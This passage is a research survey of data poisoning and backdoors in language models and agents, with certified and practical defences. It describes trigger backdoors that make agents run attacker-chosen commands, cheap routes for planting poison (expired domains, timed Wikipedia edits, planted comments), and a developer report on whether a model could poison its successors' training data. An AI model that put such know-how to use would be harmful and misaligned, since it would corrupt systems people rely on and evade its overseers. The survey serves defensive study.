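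The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers had each model continue 300 test texts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

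The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor worked about as well. The result also held when the amount of clean text varied fourfold and the model size stayed the same, which suggests that it wasn't only due to larger models learning more from each example.

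#### Other backdoors and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German rather than produce gibberish. They planted it by resuming the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective, possibly because the model then took fewer separate training steps on poisoned data.

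The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the language-switching backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for 80% success at every dataset size. A formula fitted to these results implies that a hundredfold increase in clean data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about 17%.

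The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the developer trains the model. For example, dividing the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, by 16 raised the number from 20 to 90. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that other fine-tuning attacks have also worked with tens of poisoned examples.

### Later training and more complex behaviour

A pretrained model goes through several more stages of training before release, and these might remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened. They also simulated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 almost eliminated it in Pythia. However, this training targeted the exact behaviour the backdoor produced, which a developer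 wouldn't normally know.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and a more realistic sequence of training. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. For this second stage they used only clean data, in fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

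They tested one kind of trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, and another that the attacker has to plant in text the agent reads. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, the finished agents issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on the following shares of prompts:

| Parameters | Naturally occurring trigger | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
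| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts and did about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks. A backdoor from pretraining can therefore survive later training. Larger models were more vulnerable to the same amount of poison.

But these attacks used about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single training run with 2,500, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts containing the trigger. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. The amount of poison needed therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and on later training. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of pretraining data for every model, so their results don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of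 the data matters more for this behaviour.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* argues against generalising broadly from the 250-document result for similar reasons. Producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and the largest model in the experiment was far smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. Nobody seems to have repeated their pretraining experiment at the same scale.

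### How poison reduces overall quality

Poison can also make a model worse at ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poison consisted of conversations with gibberish or French replies. They compared each poisoned model's perplexity on clean text with that of a clean model trained in the same way. The relative increase was approximately

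$$\Delta\approx C\eta^a,$$

where $\eta$ is the poisoned share of the tokens. The exponent $a$ wasn't a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training.

This is surprising because a smooth theory predicts that $a=2$. Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, with a loss of $\theta^2$ on clean data and $(\theta-1)^2$ on poison. Training on the mixture minimises

$$(1-\eta)\theta^2+\eta(\theta-1)^2,$$

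which is lowest at $\theta=\eta$. The loss on clean data is then $\eta^2$, so doubling the poison quadruples the damage. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, which is why a small shift in the weight does so little harm. Halder and colleagues proved that the damage is generally quadratic whenever the losses are smooth enough and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction from its minimum.

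Their explanation for other exponents is that rare examples carry much of the information in the data. Suppose a learner limits the influence of extreme examples to a level $\tau$. This loses some information from clean data, causing an error of order $\tau^{-\beta}$, but it also limits the error caused by poison to order $\eta\tau^\gamma$. Raising $\tau$ reduces the first error and increases the second. The two are of the same order when $\tau=\eta^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$, and since damage grows with the square of the error, it is then of order

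$$\eta^{2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}.$$

With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, for example, the exponent is 4/3, and doubling the poison multiplies the damage by about 2.5 instead of 4.

Language models don't have an explicit limit like $\tau$, but Halder and colleagues suggest that finite training time has a similar effect. A model quickly learns whatever the data strongly determine, and learns the rest slowly. Longer training captures more of both the rare clean information and the poison. Measurements on a model with 168 million parameters were consistent with the statistical pattern that this explanation requires, but the explanation remains a hypothesis for language models.

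#### Number and share

In the simplified model that Halder and colleagues solve exactly, each training example provides information about one of many separate features. If every feature has plenty of examples, the clean ones outweigh the small share that are poisoned. If each feature has only a few examples, most features have no poison at all, but a single poisoned example can dominate a feature where it appears.

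A trigger is arguably an extreme case of a feature with few examples. Suppose 250 poisoned documents contain the trigger and no clean document does. Doubling the clean data halves the poisoned share but adds no evidence about what should follow the trigger, so the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. Poison in ordinary text competes with clean examples, so its share matters there. Halder and colleagues didn't measure whether backdoors worked, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

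The near-constant number is consistent with the theorem by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody that learning remains possible under targeted poisoning if the poisoned share shrinks to zero. The theorem concerns targets drawn at random from honest data, so a trigger that never occurs in honest data can keep working without affecting the average over those targets.

### Applying the guarantees to 250 documents

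Suppose documents average 1,000 tokens. A training set of 260 billion tokens then contains 260 million documents, so 250 poisoned documents make up a fraction $\eta$ of about one in a million. The general bound for targeted poisoning is of order $d\eta$. If the VC dimension $d$ is about equal to the number of parameters, 13 billion, the bound is about 12,500. An error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound doesn't restrict it.

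Training larger models on proportionately more data doesn't help. At 20 tokens per parameter, each poisoned document adds 50 to $d\eta$, whatever the model's size. With the theorem's explicit constant, guaranteeing less than 50% error against 250 poisoned documents would require about 21 million tokens per parameter. Even then, the guarantee would cover only yes-or-no classification of randomly chosen honest inputs, not text generated after a trigger.

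Votes among models can protect any input, including one with a trigger. But to withstand 250 inserted documents, the winning answer must lead by 501 votes, so the defender would need at least 501 models even if they all agreed. Each would train on about 520 million of the 260 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of the smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained.

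The certificates based on randomness have similar problems. With bagging, even a unanimous vote can't certify anything against 250 documents if each model trains on more than about 720 million tokens. With differential privacy, a 99% to 1% vote would certify against that many only if $\varepsilon$ were below about 0.009 per document.

Voting on text also needs a definition of agreement, because a vote on complete answers might have no clear winner if each model words its answer differently.

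### Certificates for generated text

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, by Ghitu and Wicker, distinguishes two guarantees. An answer is stable if an attacker within the budget can't change any of it, and valid if the attacker can't turn it into a particular harmful answer. Changing the first word of some cleaning advice from "You" to "To" breaks stability but does no harm. Validity is meant to rule out dangerous changes, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

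Suppose 20 models vote on the next token, with ten votes for "You", eight for "To" and two for a harmful token. One poisoned example can tie the first two by switching a vote from "You" to "To". But the attacker needs to change at least five votes to tie the harmful token with the leader, because it has to catch up with both of the others.

To write a longer answer, the models vote on one token, add the winner to the text and vote again. The certificate for the whole passage is the smallest certificate for any of its tokens. This method is slow because every model has to wait for each vote before continuing. The models can instead write whole phrases and vote on those, but slight differences in wording then split the vote.

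#### Fine-tuning an agent

Ghitu and Wicker applied this to an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 groups and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test prompt, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent choose a different tool. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model.

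Training all the copies took less than two hours on one graphics card, but answering a prompt took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median fell to 163 examples.

This certificate, like the privacy certificates for fine-tuned image networks, doesn't cover pretraining, so all 500 copies could share a backdoor inherited from the original model.

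#### Preference data

Developers often train a language model on pairs of answers, with a label showing which one an annotator preferred. Ghitu and Wicker divided a dataset of this kind into 20 groups and tested three models with one to four billion parameters. They used run-off elections to certify stability and their own method to certify validity:

| Examples the attacker may change | Prompts with a stable first token | Average number of stable tokens | Average number of tokens certified against a given harmful answer |
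|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 8.0–8.3 | 20–25 |
| 5 | 91–96% | 3.2–4.5 | 18–22 |
| 9 | 42–62% | 0.8–1.3 | 8–9 |

The guarantees improve if the attacker has to use the same poisoned examples to succeed on many prompts. In batches of 100 prompts, the last figure for nine changed examples rose to between 21 and 23 tokens.

Voting also helped against a published attack far outside the certified budget. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against single models but less than 6% of the time against the vote.

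*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a way to protect a single model when an attacker can reverse up to $K$ preference labels. The paper analyses a simplified class of models in which reversing a label changes that preference pair's gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's current weights. The defender can therefore calculate in advance how much damage each reversal could do, without knowing which labels are wrong. One version of the defence deletes the $K$ pairs with the largest potential effect.

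They proved limits on how far the attack can move the trained model away from the one that clean data would have produced, provided training stays within a bounded region. But deleting pairs also changes the model. If $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$th-largest potential effect and there are $N$ pairs, their explicit limit on the change to the average gradient is

$$\frac{Ks_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{Ks_{(K+1)}}{N-K}.$$

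Without the defence, reversing $K$ labels can change the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}/N$. This is never larger than the explicit limit with deletion, so that limit doesn't show that deletion is better than doing nothing. Deletion may still help if the deleted pairs resemble the rest, because removing them then has little effect on clean training. In experiments, Yang and colleagues found deletion most useful when the attacker reversed the labels with the largest potential effect.

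#### Retrieved documents

When a user asks a question, some systems look up documents and give them to the language model with the question. An attacker can poison the document collection without touching the training data. RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, gets a separate answer from each document and combines the answers. This gives a guarantee about the output, but the model has to generate several answers to each question.

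*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines retrieved documents before the language model answers. Suppose the system retrieves eight documents, two of them poisoned, and considers all 28 pairs. Fifteen pairs contain no poison, so clean pairs are in the majority. The method represents each pair as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, finds the pair closest to most of the others, and gives the model a weighted average of that pair's two documents. With three poisoned documents, only ten pairs would be clean, so the method's guarantee would no longer hold.

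With 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the system answered 71% of questions correctly on one dataset, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. But the certificate limits only how far the numerical representation can move. Tan and colleagues don't prove that a small movement leaves the model's answer unchanged.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) protects the search step and gives a sufficient condition for robustness against a stated number of poisoned documents. None of the 91 combinations of settings in one of its tables meets the condition. Because the condition is not necessary, the defence may still work in those cases, but without a guarantee.

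## Live data pipelines and surveys of defences in use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers put the poisoned data into the training set themselves, but an outside attacker would first have to get it there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to do this.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. If a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. In 2023, $60 was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its images.

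To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in a private copy of LAION-400M, kept the captions, and trained a model on the result. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen picture 60% of the time.

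The second attack uses Wikipedia, where volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before the software reaches it, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon reverts it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, and up to 25% in some other languages. They made no edits themselves and expect that account bans and limits on editing would keep the real share lower.

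Cryptographic hashes prevent the attack through expired domains. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. If the list includes a hash for each image, the user can discard images that have changed since the maintainer collected them. Six of the datasets now include hashes, and Carlini and colleagues gave the most popular download tool an option to check them. But users who check hashes also lose images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one list from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes.

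For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting a day and then applying trusted moderators' corrections to the snapshot. They estimate that volunteers revert about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would leave a fifth as much vandalism as waiting five minutes.

They also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison data. In the two datasets they checked, only one domain had both a new owner and different images. It belonged to a domain speculator who answered every request for an image with an advert.

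### Deliberate poison in public crawls

By 2026, deliberately poisoned data had reached a public source of training data. Some opponents of AI companies run tools that feed bad data to web crawlers. One tool, Poison Fountain, generates text and code with intentional errors. Others, called tarpits, trap crawlers in endless generated pages, mainly to waste crawling time.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, looked for these tools' output in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many training sets draw on. In the crawls from January to June 2026, they found 564 distinct documents from three sites, of which only 14 came from Poison Fountain and the rest were tarpit pages. Two other sites, run by the developer of a tarpit called Iocaine, accounted for another 4,353.

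Most archived pages never become training data, because developers filter the archive first. Zhang and colleagues searched 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training set made from Common Crawl, and found one tarpit page, although the crawls they searched had captured 36 pages from that tarpit.

They also ran the tools' output through four public filtering pipelines:

- Poison Fountain's code passed the pipeline for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, 93.6% of the time. Ordinary files from GitHub passed 95.0% of the time. When the researchers checked a sample of the poisoned code by hand, 66.5% of it had errors.
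- Poison Fountain's text passed between 0.1% and 50.8% of the time, depending on the pipeline. The rule that removed most of it requires most words to contain a letter, and it removed genuine technical documentation even more often.
- Imitation tarpit pages passed FineWeb's pipeline 91.9% of the time if their paragraphs ended with full stops, and 16.4% if they didn't.

The filters therefore seem to select documents by format rather than correctness. Developers' private filters may be better, and poisoned code would have to get into public repositories before it could reach StarCoder2's pipeline. Zhang and colleagues didn't train any models on the tools' output, so its effect on a model is unknown. Fourteen documents with assorted errors are unlikely to have much effect, since they don't all train the model to give the same response to a trigger.

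### Comments, adverts and propaganda

An attacker can poison training data without owning a website, because many sites publish comments from readers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They replaced comments in archived copies of pages rather than posting any online. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Together, these rates mean that a planted comment would reach the training set from about 0.13% of all pages. Adverts didn't work because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers extract.

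Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But most of those pages have no comments. An attacker who skipped them would need only about 6,300 comments, provided every comment stayed up and the crawler visited every page. However, the planted comments averaged 38 words, about 3% of the length of Souly and colleagues' documents, so 250 of them might not be enough.

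They measured the effect by training models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included planted text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models came to prefer the favoured company. Further training on clean instructions weakened this preference, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that their command-running backdoor worked better in larger models, even after clean training. The effect of model size may therefore depend on what the poison teaches.

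There is also at least one suspected campaign by a real attacker. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. One study described a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and another found that popular chatbots cite the network's sites. These citations don't show that the network's articles affected any model's training, because a chatbot can cite pages it finds by searching the web while answering.

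None of these cases shows that an outsider's poison changed the behaviour of a model in public use.

### Realistic budgets and what certificates assume

The evidence suggests the following budgets:

| Route | What an attacker could control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expired domains | About 40,000 images in LAION-400M for $60 | Prices and ownership records |
| Timed edits | Up to 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles | Estimate from past edits |
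| Comments | 250 documents, for at least several thousand comments | Simulation |
| Poison Fountain | 14 documents in Common Crawl | Observation |

Most of these budgets are counts, because percentages can be misleading. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) concluded that the percentage of data an attacker can modify isn't a useful way to compare attacks.

Certificates that allow a fixed number of changed examples suit these attackers better than those that also limit the size of each change. Somebody who buys a domain can replace its images completely, and somebody who runs a website can write whatever they like. Somebody who posts a comment changes only a small part of a page, but researchers have tested certificates for small changes mostly on images.

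The number of models needed is a bigger problem. To withstand 40,000 replaced images, a vote would need more than 80,000 models. Each would train on about 5,000 images from LAION-400M, which is far too few for a general image model.

The defender might do better by counting domains instead of images. The proof behind voting still holds if all the images from one domain go into the same group. If $60 buys six domains, the attacker can then control at most six models. With 13 models, the other seven can outvote those six, provided all 13 would have agreed without the attack. Each model could train on about 31 million images. Grouping by domain wouldn't help against comments spread over thousands of sites, and an attacker with more money could buy more domains.

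The same idea could apply to the people that developers hire to rate answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people generated 133 million exchanges on the AI developer Anthropic's human-feedback platforms in eleven months, an average of about 2,700 each. Nothing suggests that any of them poisoned the data, and it isn't clear how much of it Anthropic used for training. But Ghitu and Wicker's certificates for preference data covered only about nine changed examples, and one dishonest contributor could easily change more than that. Putting all of each contributor's examples into one group would limit that person to changing one vote.

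A certificate also doesn't measure how much poison the data contains. Searching for known poison won't reveal the amount either, because Poison Fountain generates new text for every request.

### What official bodies and developers say they do

NIST recommends ordinary security measures against poisoning, including limits on who can change the data, records of where it came from, and hashes that users check when they download it. It also recommends filtering, but warns that finding poison in a large training set may be very difficult. Since some poison may get through, NIST advises developers to treat the model as untrusted and limit the harm its outputs can do. It lists voting and BagFlip among proposed certified defences, but doesn't report that anyone uses them in production.

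The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, concludes that securing web-scale datasets will need to become a priority.

Developers also consider attacks from inside the company. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview examines whether a model could poison the training data of future models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and notes that, for each such attack, Anthropic lists the factors that reduce the risk and estimates how much each one helps. Hashing the data wouldn't stop a model that had already poisoned it.

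Testing finished models is another common safeguard. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how the model responds to harmful requests and handles users' wellbeing. These tests can reveal a general decline in behaviour, but they would miss a backdoor unless a test prompt happened to contain the trigger.

No developer appears to have disclosed a production system that relies on a certified defence against poisoning. Companies reveal little about how they prepare their data, so such a system may still exist. Zhang and colleagues note that companies running commercial crawlers don't publish which pages they collect.

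### How defences perform under other conditions

Most developers seeking protection from backdoors therefore have to rely on defences without certificates. *SoK* examined 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 73% relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used the more demanding ImageNet. Only 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and about 5% reported the defence's running time. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, while very few clean the data before training.

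The researchers then tested about 15 defences in some 3,000 experiments, and the results varied greatly with the dataset. On ImageNet, only a defence called Metasift made the attacks fail at least 99% of the time while keeping the model reasonably accurate. The others left the backdoor working, ruined the model's accuracy or failed to finish. But on CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, Metasift reduced average accuracy to about 13% even without an attack, while another defence left it at 82%.

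Spectral signatures worked well in Tran and colleagues' own test on CIFAR-10 but did much worse on CIFAR-100. The attacks still succeeded 41% of the time on average when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, and 95% of the time when 20% was.

The experiments covered only images and used each defence's default settings, which probably made some defences look worse than they would after tuning. None of the defences tested was a voting or smoothing method with certificates, so the results don't show whether those would work better on large datasets.

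### Choosing between provenance controls and certificates

Provenance controls, such as hashes and source checks, need few resources and work on datasets of any size. A hash check stops an attacker who buys an expired domain after the maintainer has collected the data. But these controls cannot show whether the data was already poisoned when the developer collected it. A poisoned comment on a trusted site would pass, as would a Poison Fountain page with a valid hash.

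A certified defence protects against poison from any source, up to a stated amount. For pretraining, however, splitting the data among voting models would leave each model with too little, so provenance controls and filtering are the practical choice at present.

A developer could use both for fine-tuning, since the datasets can be small enough for votes like Ghitu and Wicker's. If the developer knew who wrote each example, the certificate could cover a stated number of dishonest contributors instead of a number of examples. But the developer would need to stop one person from contributing under many names. Models trained on different people's work might also agree less often, which would weaken the certificate.
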